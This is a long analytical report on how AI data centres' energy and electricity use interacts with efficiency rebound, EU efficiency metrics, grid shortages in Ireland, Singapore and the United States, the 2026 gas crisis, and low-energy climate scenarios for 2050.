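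Total energy use could level off even while people use more AI. If energy per task fell tenfold and the number of tasks grew ninefold, total energy use would drop by 10%. Energy use grew in 2025 because a very large rise in demand slightly outweighed a very large gain in efficiency, so a modest slowdown in demand could turn that growth into a decline. However, a slowdown in efficiency gains could just as easily speed up the growth, and the IEA says that improvements in AI chips are already gradually slowing. In both its High Efficiency and Headwinds cases, data centres use about twice as much electricity in 2035 as in 2025. A plateau at some point seems likely, but I see no good evidence that it will come before 2030.

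### Europe's efficiency metrics

The European Union requires data centres with a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts to report their PUE and their water usage effectiveness (WUE). PUE is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers, and WUE is its water use divided by that same amount of electricity. Lower is better for both. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a label that would sort data centres into efficiency classes based on these two numbers.

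Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2026), in *The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI*, argue that these ratios can reward growth. Imagine a data centre whose computers use 100 GWh of electricity a year and whose cooling and other overheads use 20:

| Change | Computers (GWh) | Overheads (GWh) | Total (GWh) | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 120 | 1.20 |
| The operator moves the work onto fewer servers | 60 | 16 | 76 | 1.27 |
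| The operator doubles the computing and improves the cooling | 200 | 30 | 230 | 1.15 |

The data centre that cut its electricity use by 37% gets a worse score, while the one that nearly doubled its use gets a better one. WUE has the same flaw, and it does not account for whether the water comes from a plentiful river or a town's drinking supply during a drought. Improving one score can also worsen the other, since saving water often takes more electricity.

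Onitiu and colleagues describe an "efficiency paradox", in which operators have to expand and refit their data centres to keep improving their efficiency scores. They illustrate this with a hypothetical data centre but offer little evidence that any operator has expanded for this reason. Demand for AI is a much more obvious motive. They make a stronger, narrower point that regulators who look only at PUE can't tell whether a data centre's total electricity use is rising or falling.

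They also point out that the Commission has no mechanism for tracking rebound, and they make three proposals:

- The Commission should require operators to explain the trade-offs between saving electricity and saving water, and how changes in their equipment affected the scores.
- Minimum standards should compare real savings and take account of local water shortages, with a breakdown of where the water comes from.
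- The Commission should review efficiency gains regularly, watch for diminishing returns and rebound, and let outside researchers see the data.

These proposals would improve the information but wouldn't limit anyone's energy use. A simpler addition would be to print each site's yearly electricity use next to the PUE on its label, since operators have to measure it to calculate the PUE.

### Savings and growth outside data centres

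AI could also change how much energy everyone else uses. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save 13.5 EJ a year by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy and roughly what Indonesia uses now. This is far more than data centres are likely to consume.

To get this figure, the agency collected case studies of existing AI applications and estimated the savings if whole sectors adopted them. In Brazil, for example, an AI tool predicts the temperature inside a blast furnace so that operators can use less fuel per tonne of iron. Other systems adjust heating and air conditioning or plan better routes for lorries. The estimate could be too low because it leaves out applications not yet invented, or too high because a project that works well at one steelworks may save less at another.

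The 13.5 EJ is a potential saving, not a forecast. Reaching it would require much better data and equipment, and energy companies name a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier. Only an estimated 43% of the world's electricity meters and 10% to 15% of its gas meters are smart meters. The estimate also doesn't deduct any rebound. If cheaper heating led people to keep their homes warmer, part of the saving would disappear.

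Companies sometimes defend the growth of AI data centres by pointing to savings like these. But many of the tools that produce the savings use older, much simpler machine learning, and specialised models typically need many orders of magnitude less energy than the large models behind chatbots. Society could get many of these savings with only a small part of the planned data centres, although advances in large models help improve the specialised ones.

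The IEA estimates that economic growth from AI would raise energy demand by 0.9% to 2.6%, or 6 to 19 EJ. OECD economists started with experiments on how much faster people work with AI. They used these to estimate productivity gains in each sector and country, then modelled how the gains would spread through trade. They estimated that AI would raise world GDP in 2035 by 1.3% to 3.8% compared with a future without the boost. The IEA then fed this extra GDP into its energy models to calculate the increase in energy demand.

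(The report's summary gives 1% to 4%, which looks like the range for GDP.)

Energy demand rises by only about two-thirds as much as GDP because most of the gains go to rich countries and to services such as finance, which need relatively little energy. In the high case, the increase is just enough to stop energy demand in advanced economies from falling. That would matter more to a society trying to reduce its energy use than the percentage rise in world demand suggests. These estimates assume that AI affects the economy fairly gradually, so they are of little use for judging the effects of the explosive growth that some AI researchers expect.

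It is tempting to combine these figures into a net effect:

| IEA estimate for 2035 | Energy (EJ) | Kind of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by data centres | 3.4 to 5.9 | Projection from equipment sales, including non-AI work |
| Extra demand from AI-driven growth | 6 to 19 | Exploratory result from economic and energy models |
| Savings from known uses of AI | −13.5 | Potential, if the barriers fall |

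Adding the low figures gives a net saving of about 4 EJ, and adding the high ones gives a net increase of about 11 EJ. Neither total means much, because the savings are in final energy, whereas the extra demand includes losses in power stations and refineries. The low total also combines slow economic gains from AI with very wide use of it to save energy, which is unlikely. Some effects may overlap, because a factory that cuts its fuel bill also becomes more productive. The IEA warns against adding the estimates together and includes only the data centres in its main scenarios.

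He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, tried to put savings and rebound into a single model of the United States. They estimated how much of each sector's work AI could affect, using data on the tasks in several hundred occupations, and treated a matching share of its energy use as exposed to AI. They then calculated the change in energy use:

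ΔE = αE × [(1 − η)(1 + ε) − 1] + new uses

Here E is the exposed energy, α is how widely the sector has adopted AI, η is the fall in energy per unit of output, and ε is the rise in activity (no longer an elasticity). Leaving aside new uses, energy use goes up if ε is greater than η ÷ (1 − η). The midpoints of the paper's assumptions give these values:

| Sector | Fall in energy per unit of output | Rise in activity | Rise that would cancel the saving | Paper's estimate at full adoption (EJ) |
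|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | 15% | 12% | 18% | −0.2 |
| Industry | 17% | 58% | 20% | +1.3 |
| Commercial transport | 20% | 72% | 25% | +1.2 |

The net result is an increase in energy use of about 2.3 EJ a year (90% range 0.5 to 4.3), almost three times what American data centres used in 2025. Offices save energy because cheaper heating and lighting don't make companies want much more floor space. Factories and freight companies use more because lower costs bring them more orders.

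These results depend heavily on the assumed rise in activity. He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated rebound from AI in these sectors, so they borrowed figures from other technologies, including a long-run rebound of about 32% for road transport. In rebound studies, this usually means that extra travel cancels 32% of the fuel saving. After a 20% efficiency gain, traffic would then rise by only about 8%, and fuel use would still fall. A more cautious conversion of the borrowed figures cuts the net increase in their model by about half.

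A large rise in freight is still possible, because AI might save far more on wages than on fuel. A self-driving lorry that used as much diesel as an ordinary one would still be much cheaper to run without a driver, so companies might send more goods by road, though studies of fuel efficiency can't show how many more.

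## What happened to data centres where power was scarce

Data centres have run short of power in several places, though nobody has yet had to run AI on a shrinking world energy supply. The grid around Dublin ran out of spare capacity in 2021. Singapore paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022. In the United States, waiting for a grid connection can take longer than building the data centre. The gas crisis of 2026 made electricity more expensive in much of Europe and Asia.

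### Ireland's limits on new connections

Data centres used 23% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015, according to the Central Statistics Office (CSO). Irish homes used 28%. The CSO identifies data centres by searching for known operators and looking into very large customers, so it may miss some small ones.

Nearly all of Ireland's data centres are in or near Dublin. In 2021 EirGrid, which runs the national grid, warned that the load there was close to the most the system could carry. That November the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told the grid companies to connect a new data centre only if this was consistent with the needs of the system. In practice, a developer had to find a part of the grid with spare capacity and provide its own power plant. The CRU denied that this was a moratorium, but the law firm William Fry says it had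 that effect. Amazon moved one planned data centre to London, and Microsoft looked at London, Frankfurt and Madrid, according to eMarketer's *Ireland's EirGrid dashes tech giants' cloud dreams with data center moratorium*.

| Year | Data centres' electricity use (GWh) | Growth on the year before | Share of national use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3,030 | 22% | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 31% | 18% |
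| 2023 | 6,339 | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 10% | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 10% | 23% |

Irish data centres' electricity use still nearly doubled in the four years after the limits began. KPMG's *Ireland's data centre policy reset* says development stalled, but operators who already had contracts for grid connections kept filling their buildings. The limits seem to have worked with a delay of about two years. From 2018 to 2023, Irish data centres' electricity use grew by 24% a year, twice the world rate. In 2024 and 2025 it grew by 10% a year, while the world's grew by 16% and 17%. Growth would probably have slowed anyway in a sector that had become so large, but the timing suggests the limits sent part of it abroad.

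Other users lost out as well. A grid connection planned for new housing at Castlebaggot, in west Dublin, went to data centres instead, according to AlgorithmWatch's *What Ireland's Data Center Crisis Means for the EU's AI Sovereignty Plans*. It also reports that the state and EirGrid ordered emergency gas generators at an estimated cost of €1 billion, and that grid upgrades added about €100 to the average household's bills in 2024. AlgorithmWatch campaigns on these issues, and it doesn't say how much of that €100 was due to data centres and how much to upgrades the grid needed anyway.

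Amazon dropped plans for a server-recycling factory in Dublin because the local electricity network company could not connect it in time, The Irish Times reported in *Amazon scraps plan for Dublin plant and hundreds of jobs* (2025).

Data centres also kept Ireland's new wind farms from reducing the use of fossil fuels. Hannah Daly, an energy researcher at University College Cork, found in *Data centres in the context of Ireland's carbon budgets* (2024) that data centres' demand grew by more than wind generation between 2017 and 2023. Technology companies reply that their contracts pay for wind farms. Corporate contracts accounted for half of Ireland's new renewable capacity from 2020 to 2023, but the electricity from that capacity covered only 16% of data centres' new demand.

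### From the grid to the gas network

Developers who could not get enough electricity applied for gas connections. *15 data centres awaiting decision on gas network connection* (The Irish Times, 2025) reported that by June 2025, 11 Irish data centres had contracts to connect to the gas network, with a combined maximum load of 2,100 MW. The 15 on the waiting list would have raised that to about 7,400 MW. At an efficiency of 40%, generators burning 2,100 MW of gas would produce about 840 MW of electricity, close to what all Irish data centres drew from the grid on average in 2025.

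Data centres burn far less gas than that so far. The Currency's *Gassed up* reported that their direct gas demand would rise from 477 GWh a year to 2,608 GWh by 2032. A demand of 477 GWh a year averages only 54 MW, which suggests that most of the generators were for backup. Ireland's total gas demand rose by just 2% in the first half of 2026, according to Gas Networks Ireland's *Gas remained the largest source of Ireland's electricity* (2026).

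In December 2025 the CRU replaced the 2021 limits with conditions. Any large new data centre must provide generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can match its maximum demand, and must make them available to the wholesale electricity market. Within six years of starting up, it must also match at least 80% of its yearly electricity use with new renewable generation in Ireland. The grid companies can still refuse a connection where the network is full. In return, data centres that comply will be exempt from the compulsory cuts that grid operators can order in an emergency, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025). In a severe shortage, a factory might have to shut down while a nearby data centre kept running, though the data centre's generators would also be supplying the grid.

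The six years matter because gas plants are usually quicker to build than wind farms. In The Irish Times' *Data centre expansion policy prolongs reliance on fossil fuels* (2026), Hannah Daly describes an approved data centre in Ennis, in the west, that will get two-thirds of its power from gas burned on site. In *Potential impact of the Large Energy User Connection Policy*, Bonserio and Daly (2026) modelled the effect of building all 5.8 GW of extra capacity that the CRU's market research suggested was possible. That is almost as much as Ireland's record peak demand of 6.02 GW. In their model, power stations and on-site generators would burn twice as much gas as officially projected in 2030, and five times as much in 2040.

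These results assume that gas supplies all of each project's electricity for its first six years, which is reasonable while new renewables lag behind demand. They also assume that every project goes ahead by 2040, which is much less likely because developers everywhere propose more than they build.

The gas network may now run short as well. Gas Networks Ireland studied 17 applications from data centres and power stations. Connecting them all without conditions could leave the system 9% short of gas by 2033 on a once-in-50-years winter day, or 18% short on a more cautious analysis, according to *CRU Proposed Direction on Interruptible Gas Connections* (2026) by the law firm Philip Lee. In June 2026 the CRU (2026) therefore proposed that large new customers, other than power stations serving the grid, accept a supply that the network can interrupt. A data centre that turned to gas because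 the electricity grid was full could then be among the first to lose its gas. Philip Lee suggests that operators could postpone training runs or move work to data centres in other countries, and would pay a lower tariff in return.

Building has restarted only slowly. In September 2026 Google won permission for a Dublin data centre it had applied to build more than two years earlier, as The Irish Times' *Google wins planning permission for Dublin data centre extension* (2026) reported. The same month, a data centre in Mayo lost its permission on climate grounds. Its American developer had chosen the west coast because Dublin was short of power, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre opposed by author Sally Rooney has planning overturned* (2026).

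### Singapore's pause

Singapore is short of land and clean electricity. When its government started approving data centres again in 2022, it invited proposals and compared them, partly on energy efficiency. It chose four in 2023, with a combined capacity of about 80 MW, and in 2024 it promised at least 300 MW more. This process let officials decide which computing was worth the power, whereas Ireland's old system gave connections largely to whoever had booked them first.

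Much of the growth went next door to Johor, in Malaysia, now one of the world's largest data-centre hubs. In February 2026 people there protested about the industry's water use, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The pause limited building in Singapore but probably limited computing across the region much less. Dublin's developers similarly had London and Frankfurt as alternatives. If energy supplies were shrinking everywhere, a company turned away from one city would find it much harder to get power in another.

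### American data centres and their own gas plants

An American developer can turn empty land into a very large data centre in under two years. Before connecting it, the utility has to check whether its lines, substations and power stations can carry the load at the busiest hour of the year, and it often has to build more. In *Energy and AI*, the IEA reported that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in rich countries, and that waits for transformers and cables had doubled in three years.

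Some developers are therefore building gas-fired power plants on site. Hannah Daly's column describes a campus planned in West Virginia with an 8 GW private grid run entirely on gas. The IEA expects on-site gas plants to provide 15 to 27 GW for data centres worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States. The upper figure is about 12% of the data-centre capacity it expects by then. Most developers still prefer a grid connection. The agency judged from satellite images that about a fifth of the American projects had started clearing land or building.

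Leaving the grid is expensive because a data centre then has to provide its own backup. It needs spare capacity because turbines break down and need servicing, and because an AI data centre's load can swing sharply within a second. The IEA calculates that a data centre relying on on-site gas generation needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand. One that uses 1 GW would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators, some of which would stand idle most of the time. A shortage of grid connections therefore increases the steel, copper and machinery needed for each unit of computing, whereas a steady-state economist would want a limit to reduce the use of materials.

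On-site gas may not be faster either, because so many buyers want turbines. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, and transformers and power electronics are scarce too. A developer who has a turbine and a transformer could still have to wait for AI chips, because they need high-bandwidth memory. This memory became scarce in late 2025 or early 2026, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

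None of this has stopped American growth, though it may have slowed it. The IEA says the bottlenecks have made its more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the world's AI data-centre capacity at about 30 GW at the end of 2025, and summarises an earlier article arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. It also reports that Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion building programme, had 0.3 GW running in Abilene, Texas, in April 2026, out of more than 9 GW planned by 2029. Construction was under way at six other American sites, so it is too early to tell how much of the gap is due to delay.

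### Household bills and local votes

Data centres can raise or lower other people's electricity bills. A grid has large fixed costs, so where it has capacity to spare, a new customer who uses power day and night lowers bills by spreading those costs over more sales. The IEA compares this to an airline that can charge less on a route with plenty of reliable passengers. Where supply is already tight, the utility has to build power stations and lines to serve the same customer, and prices rise. Data centres tend to push prices up because they are large, arrive quickly and cluster together. Other customers may also pay for the spare capacity that data centres reserve.

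Prices rose sharply in PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. PJM holds auctions to pay power stations for being available when needed. The price for most of the region rose more than ninefold between the auctions for 2024–25 and 2025–26, and PJM's independent market monitor named existing and forecast data centres as the main cause. Retiring power stations and new auction rules contributed. Availability payments are a small part of a household's bill, so bills rose by far less than the auction price. Regulators decide how to divide the cost and can charge data centres for the upgrades they require.

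Opposition to data centres has grown as utility bills have risen. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Voters sided against the industry on nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

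These votes are closer to a chosen limit than to a shortage. People turned down data centres that somebody was willing to build and power, which is roughly what post-growth economists hope whole societies will do. But each vote covers only a small area, and a developer can often try the next county. The voters also did not agree to use less AI or electricity themselves.

### The energy shock of 2026

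The gas crisis began at the end of February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran and gas shipments from the Gulf largely stopped. By early April, natural gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70%, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). They reached their highest level since the energy crisis of 2022–23. The IEA reports that wholesale electricity in the second quarter cost over 30% more than a year earlier in the European Union and Japan, but less than 10% more in India, which makes little of its power from imported gas. In Australia it cost about 45% less, thanks to plentiful renewable power and new batteries.

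New gas export plants, particularly in North America, replaced some of the missing supply. Several Asian and European countries burned more coal, and growth in renewable power also helped. Poorer importers such as Bangladesh and Pakistan had less electricity than they needed.

American data centres were protected by location and infrastructure, not by outbidding these countries for gas. The United States produces more gas than it uses, but its export terminals were already full before the war. Buyers in Asia couldn't get the extra gas at any price, so it stayed cheap at home. Everyone else on the same grid was protected too, so the crisis is a poor test of what AI companies could afford.

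The war damaged some data centres directly. In early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain (Soliman, 2026, *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*). The attacks disrupted Amazon's cloud services. Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, a site under construction for OpenAI that may eventually reach 5 GW. Soliman thinks the Gulf's AI plans will survive, but insurers and investors may take longer to persuade.

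Elsewhere, companies don't seem to have built much less. At the end of June, four months after the war began, The Asia Group's *AI & Data Centers* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' announced AI spending for the year at about $725 billion and called the disruption's effect "largely indirect". Announced spending doesn't show how much was built, but the IEA also raised its forecast for data centres in November. A few months of expensive gas probably didn't change many projects, because developers deciding whether to build care more about energy prices over the next ten years.

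### Whether AI companies can outbid other users

Once a data centre is built, its owner can afford high electricity prices. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about $1,000 a year for the electricity to run one Nvidia H100 chip, which rents for more than $15,000 a year. If other running costs were small, the rent would still cover electricity at ten times the price.

Chip factories can absorb even larger increases in power prices. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, used 25 TWh in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's electricity. This power cost less than 3% of TSMC's revenue. Epoch AI estimates that power prices in Asia would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten production.

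The same reasoning applies to helium, which chip factories use for cooling and as an inert gas. The Gulf supplied about a third of the world's helium before the war. Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026) reported in April that helium prices had risen sharply, but that stored helium, recycling and long-term contracts were delaying the effect on chipmakers. Experts who spoke to *The New York Times* expected chipmakers to outbid other buyers. Hospitals and laboratories also need helium, for MRI scanners and cooling superconductors, and they can't raise their prices the way Nvidia can.

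A long energy shortage would probably slow new building well before it shut down existing sites, because planned data centres are easier to stop than finished ones. Epoch AI thinks that a rise of 10% to 20% in total costs could stop some projects, particularly at smaller cloud companies with weak finances. If electricity were 8% of a site's cost, its price would have to more than double to raise total costs by 10%.

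Outbidding other users also works only when the scarce resource is for sale. In Dublin, the regulator decided who could connect to the grid, so Amazon couldn't get a connection by paying more. In a severe shortage, Taiwan could ration electricity to protect homes, though Epoch AI expects chip factories to be the last industry it would cut off. A government that cared more about votes than chip production might cut them off sooner.

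The companies in all these cases also had plenty of capital. In the second week of the war, The Information pointed out that the AI boom had begun with fairly low interest rates, cheap energy and technology companies that were "awash in cash". Expensive oil can raise inflation and interest rates, which makes borrowing more expensive even for a data centre that uses no oil. Gulf investors, whose AI investments reportedly total as much as $300 billion, also have less to invest when they can't export their oil and gas. The American cloud companies could replace that money in 2026 because their other businesses were still growing. In a decades-long decline, their customers would get poorer, and fewer could pay $15,000 a year to rent a chip.

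## Long-run scenarios that combine low energy use with AI

Researchers began estimating how little energy the world could live on years before the AI boom. *A low energy demand scenario for meeting the 1.5 degrees C target* (Grubler, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) describes a world that uses 245 EJ of final energy in 2050, about 40% less than in 2020. People in this scenario still have more living space on average, travel further and own more appliances. *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a decent life for everyone would take about 149 EJ. Data centres could use from a few percent to more than a third of these amounts in 2050, depending mainly on how fast they grow.

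### Starting from what people need

Many energy forecasts start from the economy and work out how much energy a larger GDP will require. A low-energy scenario starts from the services people use energy for, such as a warm room or a journey to work:

energy use = number of people × amount of the service per person × energy per unit of service

In Grubler and colleagues' scenario, everyone has about 30 square metres of living space by 2050, which is roughly the present average in the Global North (the richer countries) and three times the minimum for a decent life. The 1.6 billion people of the Global North would then have 47 billion square metres in total. Insulation and heat pumps cut the energy needed to heat and cool each square metre by 75%, to around 165 megajoules a year, so these homes use about 8 EJ a year. Homes in the Global South have more than four times as much floor area but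 also use only about 8 EJ for heating and cooling, because most are new, efficient and in warm places.

The researchers did the same for travel and consumer goods, then worked back to the factories, offices and freight behind them. Savings in one place lead to savings in another. If people share cars, for example, the world needs only about 850 million, half as many as before, so factories use less steel.

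| Use in 2050 | Final energy (EJ) |
|---|---|
| Industry | 107 |
| Appliances, lighting and other consumer goods | 41 |
| Passenger travel | 27 |
| Freight | 27 |
| Heating and cooling homes | 16 |
| International aviation and shipping | 10 |
| Public and commercial buildings | 8 |
| Reserve for new energy services | 8 |

(The rows add up to 244 because of rounding.)

Finally, they put this demand into a model called MESSAGE, which finds the cheapest energy supply that can meet it within a carbon budget for 1.5°C of warming. Because the model has to meet all the demand, the scenario has no energy shortages. It describes a low-energy future that people have chosen, so it is of little use for studying a forced decline.

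Millward-Hopkins and colleagues estimated the minimum energy needed to give everyone a decent life. They set the amounts of food, shelter, health care, education and transport that such a life requires, then calculated the energy needed to provide them using very efficient technology. World energy use would fall to 149 EJ, its level in the 1960s, with three times as many people as then. This estimate assumes that everyone lives at a similar, modest standard, whereas Grubler's scenario lets living standards rise well above the minimum.

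Both scenarios would be very hard to achieve. Energy use has risen since 2020, and even if it had stayed level, it would now have to fall by about 2% a year to reach 245 EJ by 2050. The rebound effect could also undo some of the savings. Grubler and colleagues acknowledge that this is a major problem, but they point to signs that demand for travel is levelling off in rich countries, and suggest taxes that would stop efficient services from becoming cheaper.

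### Computing before the AI boom

In Grubler's scenario, computing is mainly a way to save energy. Apps help people share cars, sensors turn off unused lights, and video calls replace some trips. A smartphone that draws 5 watts can do the work of more than 15 separate devices, including a camera and a satnav. Together, the separate devices would draw almost a hundred times as much power.

That comparison leaves out the infrastructure that phones depend on. By one estimate, handsets accounted for only a tenth of mobile phones' electricity use in 2010, and this infrastructure accounted for the rest. The scenario allows about 510 TWh in 2050 for computers, routers and phones in homes, a little more than all data centres used in 2025. It has no separate line for data centres, which was reasonable in 2018 because their electricity use had barely grown for eight years.

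The 8 EJ reserve (about 2,200 TWh) is the closest thing to an allowance for AI, but it has to cover every new use of energy that appears by 2050.

The decent-living estimate includes phones, a computer and access to global networks. These would let someone message a doctor or take an online course, but the estimate doesn't include AI agents.

Other scenarios from that period have the same gap. FULFILL's *Scenario Analysis Grid* (2023), from a European project on using less energy, compares these two scenarios with the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *A Societal Transformation Scenario for Staying Below 1.5C* and the IEA's *Net Zero by 2050*. All four came out between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Bergman and Foxon (2021) reviewed climate scenarios for the world, Europe and Britain, and found that researchers often considered the digital revolution and the shift to clean energy separately. They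 warned that digital technology doesn't automatically lower energy demand, because it can encourage new energy-using habits or faster economic growth.

Neither team seems to have published a version of its scenario that includes the AI boom. Three of the researchers behind the 245 EJ scenario, Charlie Wilson, Volker Krey and Keywan Riahi, have since worked on models that treat data centres as a separate sector, but these models don't limit global energy use to 245 EJ.

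### Data centres' electricity use in 2050

Most forecasts for data centres stop at 2030 or 2035. *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways* (Fan, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) projects their energy demand to 2050 under the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five standard scenarios that climate researchers use. The scenarios are sustainable growth, a continuation of past trends, a fragmented world of rival nations, growing inequality, and rapid growth that runs on fossil fuels.

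The team didn't extend forecasts of server sales, as they thought this could carry the hype of a boom decades into the future. They instead looked at how data centres' electricity use had changed as societies became more digital:

change in ln(electricity use) = β × change in ln(digital index) + regional effect

The digital index is a United Nations measure of online public services, telecommunications and education. β is the percentage by which electricity use changes when the index rises by 1%. Fan and colleagues estimated it for two periods:

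- **2010 to 2017**, when efficiency gains cancelled out rising demand: β is about −0.5.
- **2020 to 2024**, when demand grew faster than efficiency: β is about 7.5.

Leaving aside the regional effect, a 5% rise in the index would reduce electricity use by about 2% with the first value and raise it by 44% with the second.

Up to 2030, the projections follow the IEA's forecasts. After that, the two values of β give a lower and an upper bound for each pathway. The central estimate lies slightly below the midpoint between them because it is set to match the IEA's forecast of about 1,200 TWh for 2035.

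Across the five pathways, data centres' electricity use in 2050 ranges from 1,800 TWh in the fragmented world to 5,000 TWh in the one with rapid fossil-fuelled growth. In the middle pathway, where past trends continue, it reaches about 2,500 TWh, roughly five times the 2025 figure. This would be 5% of the electricity that the IEA expects the world to use in 2050 under stated policies. For use to reach only 2,500 TWh, growth would have to slow to an average of 4.9% a year after 2030.

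The uncertainty is wider than the headline range, since the middle pathway alone spans 770 to 4,300 TWh. In North America and Europe, the balance between efficiency and demand matters more than which of the five pathways the world follows. In Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, incomes and digital access matter more because the industry is at an earlier stage there.

A model with so few regions and such short periods provides little information about the next 25 years. Fan and colleagues accept this and describe their method as a way to build scenarios rather than a statistical test. A measure of online government is also a weak indicator of demand for AI. They note that it can mislead for single countries such as Ireland, which has far more data centres than domestic digital use would explain.

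The lower bound already looks too low. It assumes 700 TWh in 2035, a figure from the IEA's 2025 study, but the lowest of the IEA's current cases has 942 TWh that year. From that level, electricity use would have to fall after 2035 to reach 770 TWh by 2050. Fan and colleagues also cite an assessment in which efficiency policies would hold data centres to between 250 and 370 TWh in 2030. The IEA estimates that data centres' annual use had already exceeded 370 TWh by 2024.

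Climate models can miss growth like this completely. Energy statistics count data centres as commercial buildings, whose energy use modellers usually project from population, GDP and floor space. One such model projects that all commercial buildings in North America will use 987 TWh of electricity in 2050. In Fan's middle case, the region's data centres alone use about 1,200 TWh.

### How clean the electricity would have to be

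Fan and colleagues also calculated how much carbon dioxide data centres could emit for each kilowatt-hour they use. They started from the total that the world could emit from 2020 onwards, and gave data centres 1% of it, based on their estimated share of today's emissions. For a 67% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, the world's budget is 400 billion tonnes, so data centres get 4 billion. For a 50% chance they get 5 billion. The allowed carbon intensity is then roughly:

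allowed carbon intensity = (data centres' budget − their emissions before 2030) ÷ their electricity use from 2030 to 2050

In the middle case, data centres would use around 32,500 TWh between 2030 and 2050, and would already have emitted about 1.8 billion tonnes by 2030. This limits their emissions after 2030 to about 70 grams per kilowatt-hour under the smaller budget and 100 under the larger one, which matches the range Fan's team gives. For a 67% chance of staying below 2°C, the limit would be about 300 grams.

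The world average was about 380 grams in 2020, and in the middle pathway it falls only to 338 by 2050. Data centres that relied on this average mix would miss the 1.5°C limit even if their electricity use grew very slowly. In the middle case, buying renewable power for half their use might not be enough, but buying it for all their use would be.

Fan and colleagues consider these limits attainable because the IEA expects the average carbon intensity of the world's electricity to be below them by 2050. But data centres would have to meet them from 2030. US data centres have used electricity about 50% more carbon-intensive than the grid average, and many developers are now building gas plants on site.

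The 1% share is a political choice as much as a scientific one. With a 2% share, data centres could emit about 190 grams per kilowatt-hour and still meet the tighter 1.5°C budget, but everyone else would have to emit less. The calculation also leaves out the emissions from making servers, so the real limit would be stricter. Google's study of its own chips found that manufacturing emissions can exceed operating emissions once the electricity is clean.

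### The share of a low-energy budget

This table compares data centres' possible electricity use in 2050 with the two low-energy budgets:

| Data centres in 2050 | Electricity (TWh) | Energy (EJ) | Share of 245 EJ | Share of 149 EJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth after 2025 | 485 | 1.7 | 0.7% | 1% |
| Fan's middle case | 2,500 | 9 | 4% | 6% |
| Top of Fan's range | 5,000 | 18 | 7% | 12% |
| Growth of 15% a year from 2025 | 16,000 | 57 | 23% | 39% |

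The last row assumes that recent growth of 15% a year continues for 25 years, which would multiply data centres' electricity use by 33 and require an average supply of about 1,800 GW. It is not a forecast, but it shows how much depends on the growth rate. Growth of 7% a year would lead to roughly Fan's middle case.

If governments capped the world's annual energy use at 245 EJ, data centres using 2,500 TWh (9 EJ) would take the whole reserve for new energy services and about 1 EJ more. Cutting all other uses by less than half a percent would cover the excess, but no energy would be left for any other new technology.

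If data centres used 5,000 TWh, they would need 10 EJ more than the reserve. Other uses would have to shrink by about 4% to make room, or passenger travel alone by more than a third. In the last row, other uses would have to shrink by about a fifth. The 57 EJ would equal what the scenario allows for heating and cooling every home and running every consumer appliance.

These figures may slightly overstate the extra demand, since the scenario's allowance for commercial buildings and equipment probably covers some ordinary computing. But they leave out the energy used to make the servers, which would add about an eighth by the IEA's estimates.

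Data centres run on electricity, which together with hydrogen supplies close to 60% of final energy in Grubler's scenario, or about 147 EJ. Data centres' shares of that 147 EJ would be almost the same as those in the last column of the table.

The decent-living budget is already a minimum, so taking 9 EJ from it would leave some people without enough heating, health care or transport. It makes more sense to add the 9 EJ and consider whether the world can sustain a total of 158 EJ. The addition would be smaller if AI reduced the energy needed for those services, for example by saving patients a trip to a clinic.

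The two budgets differ by 96 EJ, roughly the energy that people in Grubler's scenario have for everything beyond a decent minimum. Data centres would use 9% of this energy in Fan's middle case, 19% at the top of the range and 60% if their demand grew by 15% a year. A low-energy society that values AI therefore seems able to supply it with 2,500 TWh, as long as AI's growth slows soon after 2030.

Data centres threaten the climate target less than these shares suggest. Grubler and colleagues found that their scenario still met the 1.5°C target when energy demand was up to 50% higher. Even 57 EJ of extra demand would use just under half of that margin. A steady-state economist would still object to the extra demand, because the lower energy budget is meant to reduce total throughput, including mining and land use, as well as carbon emissions.

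### Limits for a single sector

The Shift Project (2025), a French think tank, sets out scenarios for data centres in France that range from current trends to decarbonisation, and defines the conditions under which data centres would be compatible with climate and energy goals. It wants public debate to take account of the "dual carbon constraint", its term for having to cut emissions while supplies of fossil fuels run down.

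A limit on carbon emissions alone would barely restrict data centres in France, because most of the country's electricity is nuclear. The argument for a separate limit on their electricity use is that France needs the same low-carbon power to replace oil in cars and gas in heating. A data centre that takes that power can delay the switch even if its own emissions are tiny. Data centres can also outbid most households and many factories for electricity, so higher prices alone probably wouldn't limit their use.

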